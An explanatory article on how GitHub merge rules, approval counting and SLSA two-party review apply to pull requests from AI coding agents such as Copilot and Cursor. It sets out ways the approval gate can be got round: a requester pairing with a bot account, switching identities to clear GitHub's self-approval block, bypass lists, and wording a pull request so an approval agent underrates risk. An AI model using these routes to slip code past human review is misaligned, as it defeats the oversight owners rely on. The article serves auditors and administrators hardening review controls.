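# Repository platform controls for pull requests written by AI coding agents

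## How a hosting platform decides whether a change may be merged

Code hosting platforms such as GitHub, GitLab, Bitbucket and Azure DevOps store each software project's source code, and the history of every change to it, in a repository. Developers save their changes as commits, each of which is a snapshot of the files with an author, a time and an identifier. They work on branches, which are separate lines of commits that do not affect the main line until somebody merges them into it. A pull request, which GitLab calls a merge request, is a proposal to merge. Its page shows the proposed changes line by line, and other people can comment there before the merge.

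The main branch is usually the code that a company builds and ships, so platforms let a project's administrators set conditions on merging into it. Administrators can set how many people must approve a change, who those people are, and which automated tests must pass. The conditions that the platform enforces before a merge make up the merge gate. Platforms designed the gate for human developers who wrote code, read one another's code and each had a login. Coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks given in plain words, now do some of that work. They edit files, run tests and can open pull requests themselves, and some also review changes. The gate still checks accounts, revisions and test results, and much of what can go wrong with an agent's change can also go wrong in a pull request between two people.

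### One pull request, from branch to merge

Suppose Ruth, a developer at a small company, wants to correct how an invoicing program rounds sales tax. She makes a branch, commits a four-line fix and opens a pull request against the main branch. The repository is on GitHub, and its administrators ask for one approval.

The administrators have made main a protected branch, which means that GitHub applies a rule limiting who can change it and how. A rule can cover a single branch, all branches, or every branch whose name matches a pattern. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, a rule by default blocks deletion of the branch and force pushes, which overwrite its history. The administrators have to switch on everything else. One option requires developers to make every change through a pull request, but according to GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*, it doesn't require anyone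 to approve the pull request.

Another setting specifies how many approvals a pull request needs before it can be merged. GitHub counts an approval toward that number (a "counted approval") only if the reviewer has write permission, meaning they can already push code to the repository. On a public project, people without write permission can also approve, but their reviews appear in a separate list and have no effect on the merge.

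Ruth cannot give the required approval herself because authors cannot approve their own pull requests, according to GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*. The author, for this purpose, is the account that opened the pull request. Her colleague Daniel opens the tab of changed files, reads the diff (the comparison between her branch and main), selects "Approve" and submits his review. If he had selected "Request changes", the merge would have stayed blocked until he approved. If he were then away, anyone with write permission could dismiss his blocking review, including Ruth, unless the administrators had restricted that power to particular people or teams.

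Ruth then notices a mistake in a comment and pushes one more commit. Daniel has never seen this new head commit, the latest revision of the pull request. If the administrators have left the relevant option off, his earlier approval still counts. This is called a stale approval. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, warns in *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* that an attacker could wait for the approval and add dangerous code just before the merge.

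When stale-approval dismissal is on, GitHub records the state of the diff when Daniel approves and cancels his approval if the diff later changes. Ruth's push would change it. Using the button to update her branch from main, or merging a related pull request, might also change it, since either can alter the difference between the two branches. GitHub also cancels the approval if the merge base, the last commit the two branches share, moves and brings in new changes after the review. *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (GitHub, 2023) announced this treatment of merge bases. It also announced a fix for a fault that combined approvals across pull requests, which meant a change could reach a protected branch without any one pull request having the approval it needed.

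Last-push approval is a milder option than dismissing earlier approvals after each new push. It keeps those approvals and requires only that someone other than the person who made the latest push approve that push. GitHub suggests it as a compromise for large pull requests with many reviewers, who would otherwise all have to review again after each correction. GitHub recommends dismissal to teams worried that someone will slip unapproved code into an approved pull request.

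In Ruth's case, dismissing stale approvals and requiring last-push approval both mean that Daniel or another colleague has to look again. The two settings differ if Daniel spots the mistake himself, pushes the fix to Ruth's branch and then approves. The ban on self-approval does not apply to him because he did not open the pull request, and his approval is not stale because it is newer than his commit. If only one approval is required, lines that nobody but Daniel has read can now enter main. Last-push approval prevents this, but it means the team has to find a third person to approve even a typo fix, since Daniel pushed last and Ruth is the author.

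A required check is an automated test or other job that must succeed before GitHub allows a merge. GitHub also accepts neutral and skipped results, so a job that tested nothing may not block the merge. Any person or program with write permission can set the status of any check, but administrators can require that a check's result come from one specific GitHub App, a kind of registered software integration. By default, required checks are strict, which means the branch must also be up to date with main, so that the tests have run on the combined code that will exist after the merge. Teams that choose the loose form run fewer tests and accept the risk that two changes that each work alone may break main together.

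A repository can contain a file named CODEOWNERS that assigns paths to the people or teams responsible for them. A file that involves tax rounding, for example, can be assigned to a programmer who understands it. When someone opens a pull request that changes an owned file, GitHub requests a review from its code owner, unless the pull request is still a draft. GitHub's *About code owners* says that the owner's approval is optional unless an administrator requires it, and that when a path has several owners, approval from any one of them is enough.

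Administrators can set nearly all of these conditions in either a branch protection rule or a ruleset. Branch protection rules are older, and only one applies to a branch at a time. A ruleset is a named list of rules that can cover one repository or many in an organization. Several rulesets can apply to the same branch, alongside a branch protection rule, and where they differ on the same point GitHub applies the strictest version, according to GitHub's *About rulesets*. If Ruth's company later adopts an organization-wide ruleset that requires two approvals, her repository will require two instead of one, even if nobody edits the repository's own rule. Anyone who can read a repository can also view its active rulesets, so a developer or an auditor can see what they require without administrator access.

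By default, a branch protection rule does not apply to the repository's administrators or to anyone whose role includes permission to bypass branch protections. They can merge a pull request without approval unless someone turns on a separate setting that extends the rule to them. In a ruleset, administrators instead list who may bypass it. The list can include roles, teams and GitHub Apps, so software can have standing permission to skip review. GitHub's *Managing rulesets for repositories in your organization* describes a dashboard of rule activity where an organization owner can find the repositories with the most bypasses.

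Once Daniel has approved the pull request and the checks have passed, Ruth merges it. GitHub can also merge a pull request automatically once it meets the last condition. With that setting on, the final approval is the last step a person takes, and it sometimes comes before the tests have finished.

### What the platform records about an approval

Daniel's approval leaves a short record that other programs can fetch through GitHub's API, the platform's interface for software. GitHub's *REST API endpoints for pull request reviews* includes a sample. The record lists the reviewer's account and its type, the state of the review (in this case, approved), the identifier of the reviewed commit, the submission time, the account's standing in the project, and any text the reviewer wrote. GitHub requires text only when a reviewer comments or requests changes, so a reviewer can approve without giving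 a reason.

The sample record has no field for whether Daniel opened the changed files, how long he spent on them, whether he ran the program, or whether he thought about the decision before approving. GitHub's instructions take reviewers through the changed files before they approve, but the record would look the same if Daniel had skipped that step. An auditor who finds an approval ten seconds after a thousand-line push can only infer from the two timestamps that the reviewer did not read the change carefully.

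A program can also approve a pull request without using the web page. It sends GitHub a single request with the number of the pull request, the word "APPROVE" and a token, a secret string used in place of a password. The token needs permission to write to pull requests. The program may name the commit it is approving; otherwise, GitHub uses the most recent one. The resulting review has the same form as Daniel's and appears under the account the token belongs to.

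An approval record is good evidence that a person or program using a particular account approved a particular revision at a particular time. That is enough for the merge gate, which checks only whether the account has write permission, whether it belongs to the change's author, and whether the approval is still current. Concluding that the account's owner thinks the change is right has always required an assumption about how people use their accounts. That assumption was fairly safe when people had no practical way to review code except to do it themselves.

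### Whose account it is

Everyone on GitHub acts through a user account, and their activity appears under its name. GitHub intends these accounts for humans but also lets people create them for automation. It calls such an account a machine user, though the usual term elsewhere is service account. A machine user has a username and a profile, and an administrator can give it write permission. Because it is still a user account, the account type in its reviews presumably reads "User", as it does in Daniel's, and a colleague would have to recognize it by its name.

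Software can also act through a person's account. The simplest way is with a personal access token, which a user generates and gives to a script or tool. According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, a token can do whatever its owner can do, except what the owner excluded when creating it. If Daniel gives a script a token with the right permissions and the script approves Ruth's pull request, GitHub records the approval as Daniel's.

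Tools that many people use generally ask for authorization instead, and the kind of tool affects what others can see. An OAuth app, the older kind, can act only on behalf of a user, and GitHub acknowledges that such apps give no indication that software performed the action. When a GitHub App acts for a user, others can see that the app was involved. A comment it posts, for example, shows the user's picture with a small app badge over the corner. GitHub also records the type of token in any resulting audit-log entry, though it still lists the user as the one who acted. Administrators cannot use either the badge or the token type as a condition for counting an approval.

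A GitHub App can also act as itself. It then authenticates as what GitHub calls an installation, and its activity appears under the app's name. This identity does not take up a paid seat, and it remains when the person who installed the app leaves the company. An app acting as itself and a service account are both bot identities, meaning accounts that belong to software rather than to a person.

A coding agent may run on a developer's laptop under the developer's own login, use a token the developer gives it, or work through an app or service account that a company sets up. The platform treats the same code differently depending on which identity opens the pull request. If a developer named Ruth asks an agent for a tax fix and it opens the pull request with her token, Ruth is the author and somebody else must approve. If the agent uses a bot identity, the ordinary rule bars only the bot from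 approving, so Ruth may be free to approve the change she requested. GitHub has a special rule against this for its own agent, Copilot. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* states that the requester's approval will not count toward the required number.

### Why two people, and which two

If one person can put code into a product alone, one dishonest person can sabotage it, an outsider can do the same with one stolen password, and an honest mistake goes straight to customers. Requiring a second person to read and approve each change makes all three less likely. Ruth's company requires one approval and bans self-approval, aiming for exactly two people per change.

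The same idea is a formal requirement in SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a specification that organizations use to show how far others can trust their software and the way they produced it. Version 1.2 (SLSA, 2025) added a Source Track, which covers writing, reviewing and managing source code. Of its four levels, Level 1 requires version control, Level 2 a reliable history, Level 3 continuously enforced technical controls, and Level 4 two-party review. The current text, SLSA's *Source*, requires a change to a protected branch at Level 4 to be "agreed to by two or more trusted persons prior to submission". A change meets this requirement if the uploader and the reviewer are different trusted persons, or if two different trusted persons review it.

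SLSA requires the final revision to be reviewed, so any alteration made during review must be reviewed too. Ruth's late commit would therefore need another review, as would Daniel's correction if nobody else had read it. A GitHub repository that requires one approval, but neither dismisses stale approvals nor requires approval of the last push, can let both through, so it would fall short of Level 4 while appearing to practise two-person review. The control must also be continuous. If an administrator switches it off for an afternoon and a revision enters the branch during that time, the organization can claim the control only from a new starting point.

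SLSA defines a trusted person as a human whom the organization has authorized to propose and approve changes. It has a separate category for software, the trusted robot, which acts only in explicitly defined contexts and whose identity and code no one can influence unilaterally. An organization may permanently exempt a trusted robot from a policy, including two-party review. SLSA's examples are bots that move code from one repository to another and Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating the outside packages a project relies on.

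This scheme fits coding agents poorly. If an agent uploads a change under a bot identity, the uploader is not a trusted person, so the first combination is unavailable. On a strict reading, two humans must then review the change, where one would have sufficed for Ruth's own code. An organization might reply that the requester is the real uploader and the agent merely a tool, in which case one other person is enough. SLSA does not define "uploader", and the text supports either reading. The exception for robots helps little, because the definition of a trusted robot covers its code but not its instructions. Unlike Dependabot, which does one narrow job, an agent follows whatever instructions its requester types, so a single employee can determine what it writes even if no single employee can alter its code.

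The stricter reading has some support in SLSA's history. An earlier version describes an attacker who opens a pull request from one account and approves it from another, commonly by influencing a robot account that has permission to contribute or review. A person who controls a robot account as well as a personal one can then pass as two people, because the platform can count only accounts. The remedies listed are to keep bots from contributing or reviewing, or to require more human reviews when they do.

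SLSA's *Source integrity threats*, from a 2023 release candidate, places three threats outside SLSA's scope: a reviewer approves a change without actually reviewing it ("rubber stamping"), someone tricks a reviewer with harmless-looking code, or two trusted persons conspire. The entry on conspiracy explains that SLSA uses "two trusted persons" as a proxy for the intent of the software's producer.

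## GitHub's Copilot agent: the person who asked cannot supply the approval

When Ruth asks an agent for the sales-tax fix and it opens the pull request under a bot identity, the ban on self-approval applies only to the bot. Ruth could then give the one required approval herself, which leaves a gap in the two-person rule. If she wrongly believes that tax should be rounded on each line of an invoice and not on the total, she will put that in her instructions and see nothing wrong with code that follows them.

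If a repository requires approvals, the person who gives a task to GitHub's own agent, Copilot cloud agent (formerly Copilot coding agent), cannot supply one for the resulting pull request. A developer can start the agent by assigning it an issue, which is an entry in a project's list of bugs and requests. The agent then edits code and runs tests in a temporary environment. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, a session lasts at most 59 minutes and each task produces at most one pull request. When the agent finishes, it still requests a review from the person who gave it the task.

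### What the agent cannot do

In April 2026, GitHub's *Risks and mitigations for GitHub Copilot coding agent* listed the agent's other limits. The agent cannot approve or merge a pull request. Its own pull requests remain drafts, which GitHub will not merge, until a person marks them as ready for review. Only people with write permission can set the agent to work. It can push to just one branch, either a new one whose name begins with "copilot/" or the branch of an existing pull request where somebody has asked for its help. Branch protections and required checks apply to it as they do to a person.

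None of these limits requires a second person. GitHub wrote that a human must review and merge the agent's drafts, but that human can be Ruth. If her administrators require no approvals, she can mark the draft as ready and merge it without reading it. The requester rule has an effect only where a repository requires at least one approval.

GitHub's instructions for reviewers still included the requester rule in September 2026. The evidence for the bans on approving and merging is a little older. GitHub's *Application card*, a July 2026 summary of how its agents work, repeats the limits on who can start the cloud agent and where it can push, but its list of safeguards for that agent omits both bans. This is weak evidence that GitHub has lifted them, because the list also omits the requester rule, which was still in force two months later.

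They do not extend to every product named Copilot. Since September 2026, administrators have been able to let Copilot code review, a separate automated reviewer, give approvals that count, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). GitHub also offers Agent Merge, in which Copilot watches a pull request and fixes whatever blocks the merge. GitHub's one-sentence description gives failing automated jobs and merge conflicts as examples, but does not mention missing approvals or make clear whether Copilot or a person completes the merge.

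### From a forbidden approval to an uncounted one

On 23 July 2025, GitHub's *Reviewing a pull request created by Copilot* told developers "you won't be able to approve" a pull request they had started by assigning an issue to Copilot. By 30 July, GitHub had rewritten the passage to say that the developer could approve, but the approval would not count toward the required number. Both versions require somebody else to approve.

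The first wording implies that Ruth could not submit an approval at all, just as if she had opened the pull request herself. Under the second, she can select "Approve" and submit her review, but the merge stays blocked until Daniel also approves. This may puzzle her if she has not read the instructions.

The difference in the record matters more to an auditor. Under the first wording, Ruth could not submit an approving review. Now she can, and GitHub's sample review record has no field that shows whether an approval counted. A script that checks for an approval from anyone with write permission, other than the author account, would wrongly count Ruth's as independent. To avoid this, the script has to identify the requester, which it can do from the agent's commits. They name the requester as co-author and link to the session log.

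The requester's approval, though GitHub does not count it, can help meet the strict reading of SLSA's Level 4, which requires two people to review an agent's change. GitHub's rule is closer to the lenient reading, which treats the requester as the uploader. With one required approval, GitHub makes sure that Daniel has approved the code, but Ruth, who requested it, may never have read it. Requiring two approvals would not make her read it either, since the second would have to come from a third person. Ruth and Daniel can still agree between themselves that the requester always approves too, and an auditor can later check for both approvals.

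Some of GitHub's other documentation was not updated to match the change. The April 2026 list of risks still stated that GitHub prevents the requester from approving, and Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*, a training page from GitHub's parent company, also states that the requester can't approve. The instructions for reviewers are probably right, because they are more specific and were updated more recently than GitHub's list.

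GitHub also broadened its description of the requester. Both July 2025 versions referred to a person who assigned an issue to Copilot. By May 2026, GitHub was applying the rule to anyone who asks Copilot to create a pull request, wording that also fits tasks started from a chat window or a code editor. In the shorter September 2026 version, GitHub says only that an approval won't count if it comes from the person whose review Copilot requested.

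### How many people a team needs

If *n* people have write permission and one of them opens a pull request, the other *n* − 1 can give an approval that counts. The team can therefore merge only if *n* − 1 is at least *r*, the number of required approvals. When a bot opens the pull request and no special rule applies, all *n* people can approve it. GitHub's requester rule reduces that number to *n* − 1, the same as for a change that a person wrote.

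| People with write permission | Required approvals | Eligible approvers without the requester rule | Eligible approvers with it | Outcome with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Blocked |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Blocked |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | The one colleague must approve |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Blocked |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 | Any one of four colleagues can approve |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | 4 | Any two of four colleagues can approve |

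If a repository requires *r* approvals, the rule means that at least *r* + 1 people take part in every merge, counting the requester. Without it, *r* people are enough, so the requester could act alone in a repository that requires one approval. A team of five that requires two approvals would be safer even without the rule, because someone other than the requester would have to give at least one approval. The rule would still reduce the possible pairs of approvers from ten to six by excluding the four that include the requester.

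In the row for two people and two required approvals, with no requester rule, Ruth and Daniel could never merge code that either of them had written, because only the other could approve it. But they could merge anything the agent wrote, because both could approve it. The requester rule leaves the agent's code one approval short too, so the team has to require fewer approvals or find a third person.

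A two-person team that requires one approval can work normally as long as both people are available, but it can get stuck if it also turns on last-push approval. Suppose Ruth asks Copilot for a change and Daniel pushes a small correction to it. Daniel can't satisfy the last-push setting because he pushed last, and Ruth's approval doesn't count toward the required number because she requested the change. If GitHub applies both rules as written, the team needs a third person to approve that revision.

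A developer working alone cannot meet even a one-approval requirement, whether she or Copilot writes the code. She can set the number to zero, or use the bypass that administrators have by default under branch protection rules. She loses little by setting it to zero, because she had no second person to approve the code anyway, and she can still require tests to pass. GitHub (2026) announced in August that Copilot code review could automatically review pull requests opened by bots, including the cloud agent. The announcement came a few days before GitHub let Copilot code review approve pull requests, so it does not settle whether those approvals count toward the requirement on the agent's own pull requests.

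### Whose name goes on the work

Since June 2026, a GitHub search for pull requests by Ruth has returned both the ones she opened and the ones Copilot opened at her direction, according to GitHub's *Copilot-authored pull requests now included in author searches*. GitHub's new dashboard shows the author of the Copilot ones as "username with Copilot". GitHub presented the search change as a convenience for people who want to find all the pull requests they are responsible for in one search.

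GitHub scheduled the same change for its programming interfaces on 16 July, which can affect a company's figures. A script that counts Ruth's pull requests through an author search would start to include the agent's, so her output could seem to jump. The change concerns search results and labels, and GitHub did not announce any change to who may approve. It brings the display closer to the approval rule, which had already treated the requester much like an author for almost a year. Automatically generated release notes, which used to credit only Copilot for its merged pull requests, now also credit the requester "with @copilot", according to GitHub's *Generated release notes credit you for Copilot pull requests* (2026).

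Individual commits also name both, with Copilot as author and the requester as co-author. For a long time, however, Copilot did not sign its commits. A signature lets GitHub verify who made a commit and that nobody has altered it since, and administrators can require one on every commit. In the GitHub forum post *Copilot Coding Agent's commits are unsigned, PR merging blocked*, typed-sigterm reported that the agent's work could not be merged in a repository with that requirement. A reply suggested that Copilot sign with the user's own key. That would have satisfied the rule, but it would also have put Ruth's signature on code she had not written and might not have read.

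GitHub fixed the problem on 3 April 2026 by having the agent sign its commits as itself. Until then, according to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026), the agent could not work at all in repositories that require signed commits. Its commits now carry GitHub's "Verified" label, which confirms that they came from the agent and have not been altered, but not that the code is correct.

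Other rules can still block the agent, such as one that accepts commits only from particular authors. GitHub suggests adding Copilot to the ruleset's bypass list. A bypass applies to the whole ruleset, so if that ruleset also requires approvals or tests, Copilot is exempt from those too. The repository would then rely on the agent's own limits on pushing and merging for protection that the ruleset used to provide. It is safer to put the author rule in a separate ruleset and let Copilot bypass only that one.

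### When several people direct the agent

Anyone with write permission can give Copilot further instructions on a pull request it has opened. In July 2025 the agent considered every comment from these people and decided whether to act on it, so it might have acted on a remark that a reviewer didn't mean as an instruction. In August GitHub restricted the agent to comments that mention @copilot, as GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025) explains.

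Suppose Ruth requested the tax fix, and Daniel, while reviewing it, tells Copilot to also change how the program rounds refunds. Copilot pushes the new code and Daniel approves. GitHub's May 2026 wording excludes approval from the person who asked Copilot to create the pull request, which is Ruth. Read literally, it allows Daniel's approval to count even though he requested part of the code. GitHub has the information needed to exclude him, because it lists whoever requested a change as a co-author of the resulting commits. GitHub's instructions do not specify whether it uses that information when it counts approvals.

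If Daniel had pushed a correction to Ruth's branch himself and then approved it, last-push approval would have stopped him. It may not stop him here, because Copilot made the latest push. GitHub doesn't say whether it treats the person who instructed the agent as the one who pushed.

The same question comes up when Copilot works on a pull request that a person opened. In October 2025, when a developer mentioned Copilot on an existing pull request, Copilot opened a second one on top of it. The original did not change until somebody merged the second into its branch, according to GitHub's *Ask Copilot coding agent to make changes in any pull request* (2025). In March 2026 GitHub changed the default, and Copilot now pushes straight to the existing branch. Developers can still ask for a separate pull request, according to GitHub's *Ask @copilot to make changes to a pull request*.

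If Daniel uses this on a pull request that Ruth wrote by hand, Copilot makes the change he asked for and then requests his review. He is not the author and did not ask Copilot to create the pull request, so neither ban clearly applies to him. GitHub's instructions for this feature do not say whether his approval counts. If it does, he can get code into the main branch that nobody else has read. A cautious team could agree that anyone who instructs the agent on a pull request will not approve it. On a two-person team, nobody could then approve a pull request once both people had instructed the agent on it.

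Adding code matters less when the requester does it. GitHub invites Ruth to push commits directly to Copilot's branch and does not mention any effect on who may approve. Her approval already did not count, so Daniel's is still required. If she pushes after he has approved, the settings for stale approvals and last-push approval determine whether he must review the pull request again, as on any other.

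### Scheduled tasks and other companies' agents

The requester rule requires GitHub to identify one person who asked for the change, but that person may not have written the instructions. On a public project, a stranger might write the issue that Ruth assigns to Copilot. GitHub removes hidden text from issues and doesn't show the agent comments by people without write permission, but the issue's visible description still shapes the code. Ruth is then reviewing work based on someone else's description, so her review is more independent than usual, but her approval still doesn't count because she assigned the issue.

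Scheduled work can have no obvious requester. GitHub's *Schedule and automate tasks with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) gives the example of a nightly job that looks for failing tests, attempts a fix and opens a draft pull request. Other automations can start when somebody opens an issue. The announcement does not specify whether GitHub treats the requester as the person who set up the automation, the person whose issue triggered it, or nobody. If nobody counts as the requester, the employee who wrote the automation's instructions could supply the only required approval for every pull request it opens.

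GitHub also lets other companies' agents work inside its repositories, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. In June 2026 it extended Copilot's automatic security checks to code written by these agents. According to GitHub's *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026), the checks look for vulnerabilities, unsafe dependencies and exposed passwords or keys. The announcement does not extend the requester rule to these agents, and GitHub's instructions for reviewers mention only Copilot. An administrator can test whether the rule applies to an agent by asking it for a harmless change in a test repository that requires one approval, approving the change from the same account, and seeing whether GitHub allows the merge.

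## Cursor: how the recorded author changes who may approve

A team that uses another company's agent has to assume that GitHub's requester rule for Copilot does not apply, leaving only the ordinary ban on authors approving their own pull requests. Cursor, which makes a code editor and coding agents, is a useful example because its agents can open a pull request under a developer's name or the bot identity cursor[bot].

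Cursor's cloud agents run on remote machines. A developer can start one directly or set up an automation, which starts an agent on a schedule or in response to an event such as a new bug report.

### How Cursor picks the author

Some customers wanted pull requests to carry a bot's name. In *Is it possible to have agents open PRs with another GitHub account?*, ThiagoMaia1 asked for a different author because agents started from Slack always opened pull requests under the customer's own name. By May 2026 another customer had reported the reverse problem in the forum thread *Cursor automation create pr as "cursor" instead of as user*. This customer said a private automation had opened its pull request as Cursor, although according to the documentation it should have used the customer's own account.

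Cursor's support staff replied that the pull request's author depends on which GitHub token is available. If the developer has linked a personal GitHub account to Cursor, the agent uses that authorization and the pull request appears under the developer's name. Otherwise the agent uses the token from the team's installation of the Cursor GitHub App, and the author is cursor[bot]. Support agreed that the documentation was misleading.

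Suppose Ruth and Daniel each set up the same automation in a repository that requires one approval, but only Ruth has linked her GitHub account. Ruth can't approve her automation's pull requests, so Daniel has to. Daniel can approve and merge his automation's pull requests alone. Neither of them chose this difference, and an administrator reading the repository's rules wouldn't see it.

Cursor's current documentation, *Automations*, says that a pull request's author depends on the "Run as" setting. An automation that runs as "Me" opens pull requests under that person's GitHub account, and one that runs as a service account opens them as cursor. *Automations* does not mention the fallback, so it is unclear whether Daniel's automation would still use the bot's name. He can check the author of one of its pull requests to find out.

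The same setting also determines who pays. Cursor bills the individual when an automation runs as "Me" and the team when it runs as a service account. An administrator who switches an automation to a service account for billing reasons may therefore also allow the employee who wrote its instructions to approve its pull requests.

Cursor creates a separate service account for each of these automations in its own system, but on GitHub they all open pull requests under the same name. In *Allow different bot names for automation*, a customer with one automation that wrote features and another that reviewed pull requests wanted to tell their comments apart. Support suggested instructing each one to state its role in its comments. That helps readers, but GitHub does not use comment text to decide whether an approval counts.

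Programs can also start Cursor's agents. According to Cursor's *Cloud Agents API v0 (legacy)*, a pull request created this way opens under the user's name by default. If the program chooses the Cursor app as the author, Cursor adds the user as a reviewer unless the program turns that off. Ruth then receives a request to review the code she asked for, and her approval is enough to merge it. Notion, which makes software for shared notes and documents, also lets its customers start Cursor agents. It recommends a service account for agents that a team shares, so the pull request doesn't show the name of the person who started the run.

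Commits follow a different rule. Cloud agents always commit as "Cursor Agent" and list the person as co-author, according to support's reply in *Commit attribution opt-out ignored*. If Ruth's name is on the pull request, Daniel can still tell from the commits that an agent wrote the code. An auditor may not be able to tell later, because a team can change the author by combining or amending the commits at the merge, as support also pointed out.

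### Who can approve under each account

The table below assumes a GitHub repository that requires one approval, which doesn't have to come from a code owner. Ruth has asked a Cursor agent for the tax fix, Daniel is her colleague, and the team has an automation that reviews pull requests. The reviewing bot has write permission, so its approval counts.

| Account that opens the pull request | Can Ruth approve? | Can Daniel approve? | Can the reviewing bot approve? | Must a person other than Ruth approve? |
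|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's own login | No | Yes | Yes | No, the bot's approval is enough |
| cursor[bot], which also does the reviewing | Yes | Yes | No | No, Ruth's approval is enough |
| A bot for writing, with a separate bot for reviewing | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, Ruth's or the reviewing bot's approval is enough |

If the team has no bot that approves pull requests, only one of these arrangements, opening the pull request under Ruth's login, guarantees that someone other than Ruth approves it. Once the team adds such a bot, that guarantee is lost. Approval by a person is then required only when the pull request is opened under the shared cursor[bot] account, and that person can be Ruth.

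Requiring more approvals helps, but the number a team needs depends on the author account. To ensure that a second person takes part, the team has to require more approvals than the requester and the bots can supply between them. When Ruth's login is the author, one bot can approve but Ruth can't, so the team has to require two approvals. It also has to require two when cursor[bot] both writes and reviews the code, because Ruth can then approve but the bot can't. When separate bots write and review, Ruth and the reviewing bot can both approve, so the team has to require three.

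### An approval that GitHub refused

By June 2026, one Cursor customer had an automation that approved low-risk pull requests and found reviewers for the rest. In the forum thread *Automation to auto approve PRs blocked for cursor pull requests*, the customer reported that the automation couldn't approve pull requests from their other Cursor automations. Somebody still had to click "Approve" on each one, including the minor documentation updates that the customer had most wanted to approve automatically.

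Support replied that GitHub was blocking the approval because it bans self-approval and both automations acted as cursor[bot]. Support advised using a different identity for each step, either by opening the pull request under the customer's own name or by having a separate GitHub App approve it. Cursor had a request in its backlog to let customers configure the author, but support couldn't say when that would happen.

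Either arrangement would get the approval accepted without anyone else reading the code. If the customer's name is on the pull request, GitHub records a person as author and a bot as approver, even if that person was away while both automations ran. With a separate app, it records two bots. The refusal had at least meant that one person had to open the page and click a button. SLSA's earlier warning about someone who controls both a robot account and a personal one applies here, although this customer was trying to save time, not sneak anything in.

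The customer's aim was reasonable. Many teams would accept a typo fix in the documentation without human review, and a second agent with its own instructions might catch the first one's mistake. Cursor also lets customers choose the model for each automation, so the reviewer can be a different model from the writer. But GitHub's ban compares accounts, so it blocks a different model that shares the writer's account and allows the same model to approve its own work from another account. A team that wants some changes to skip human review should write that policy down, because an auditor who sees two accounts on a pull request may otherwise assume that two people took part.

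Last-push approval may restore the need for a second person when Ruth's login is the author. In *Cursor Cloud Self Hosted*, support explained that agents on Cursor's own machines push code with the Cursor app's token. GitHub should then treat cursor[bot] as the latest pusher, so an approval from cursor[bot] would not satisfy the setting. Ruth can't approve her own pull request either, so Daniel would have to. This doesn't work if a separate bot reviews the code, and it may not work for agents on a company's own machines, which push with different credentials.

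According to Cursor's current documentation, the refusal would still happen if the writing automation ran as a service account, because both its pull requests and all of Cursor's approvals would come from cursor. The refusal would not happen if the automation ran as "Me" and opened its pull requests under a person's name.

### How Cursor's Approval Agent decides

Cursor also offers a ready-made agent, now called PR Routing & Approval. Cursor's *PR Routing & Approval* states that the agent can assign reviewers and approve low-risk changes but "does not replace a full code review". In June 2026 Cursor called the product Approval Agents, according to a copy of its documentation in Tech Dev Notes' *pages/approval-agents.txt* (2026).

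The agent can rate the risk of each pull request, and the team sets the highest level it may approve. Cursor doesn't list its default criteria there, but it publishes a template for a similar automation, *Assess PR risk and assign reviewers*, that has five levels. The agent approves changes at the lowest level and usually at the next one up. From medium risk upward it has to find human reviewers, and it may not approve anything that needs a code owner's approval. Ruth's four-line tax fix could count as a "clearly scoped bug fix" (very low risk), a narrow change to the program's logic (low), or a change to billing (medium). The template tells the agent to lean toward human review when the risk is unclear, but this depends on the agent recognizing that it is unclear.

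The template also tells the agent to judge risk from the code and to ignore any instructions or reassurances in the pull request, since an author might label a dangerous change "documentation-only". That is sensible advice, but the agent is a language model, and a cleverly worded pull request might still lead it to underestimate the risk. GitHub's ban on self-approval applies regardless of what the pull request says.

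Teams can add their own rules in files named APPROVAL_POLICY.md. For each changed file, the agent looks for a policy in the same folder and in every folder above it, and the closest policy has priority. ROUTING.md lists areas of the product and the policies that apply to each. These policies override the risk threshold that the team set in Cursor, so a sentence in a folder's policy file could allow the agent to approve changes above that threshold. If two policies conflict and neither is clearly more specific, the agent follows the stricter one and avoids approving.

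Ruth can't loosen a policy and benefit from the change in the same pull request. The agent uses the version on the branch she wants to merge into, or requires human review if it can't determine that version. Once her edit is in the main branch, though, the looser policy applies to her next pull request. A team that relies on these files should therefore have a person read every change to them.

The instructions in Cursor's settings need similar protection. On Team plans, every member can edit the agent, including the custom prompt that describes which changes are safe to approve, so Ruth could rewrite the criteria for approving her own code. On Enterprise plans, only administrators can edit the agent. Under the June 2026 documentation, as copied by Tech Dev Notes, team members without administrator rights could only view these agents.

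Some teams may want to make the agent's result a required check. By default, the check succeeds whenever the agent finishes its run, even if the agent decided not to approve, so a pull request it rejected can still pass the required check. Cursor offers an option that makes the check fail unless the agent approves.

### When the bug report is missing

The Approval Agent can also use findings from Bugbot, Cursor's automated bug reviewer, and from Cursor's security agents. If either finds something that needs human review, the Approval Agent won't approve the pull request. It waits up to about eight minutes for a check that is still running and withholds approval if the check hasn't finished by then.

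The Approval Agent is less cautious when Bugbot skipped the latest commit, and decides without Bugbot's findings. Bugbot skips drafts by default, and a team can also set it to run only once per pull request. With the once-only setting, if Bugbot finds nothing wrong with Ruth's first revision and her agent then pushes another, the Approval Agent can approve the new revision although Bugbot has never examined it. Cursor's help page *Automations* advises teams with that setting to avoid pushing commits after Bugbot's review.

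In mid-2026 a customer, Reid_Greer, ran into the opposite problem and posted the Approval Agent's output for a Cursor cloud agent's pull request in *Approval Agent won't approve Cloud Agent-created PRs*. The Approval Agent had rated the pull request low risk, found no policy files, and noted that Bugbot had passed it. It still withheld approval because Bugbot had not left a review comment. A Cursor staff member suggested adding an instruction to approve when the check passes without a comment. Staff later said they had changed the agent so that a missing comment should no longer prevent approval.

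This is one customer's report, and the mistake was safe because it only meant that a person had to review the pull request. The suggested remedy is more informative, because it shows that one sentence in a prompt can change which pull requests need human review.

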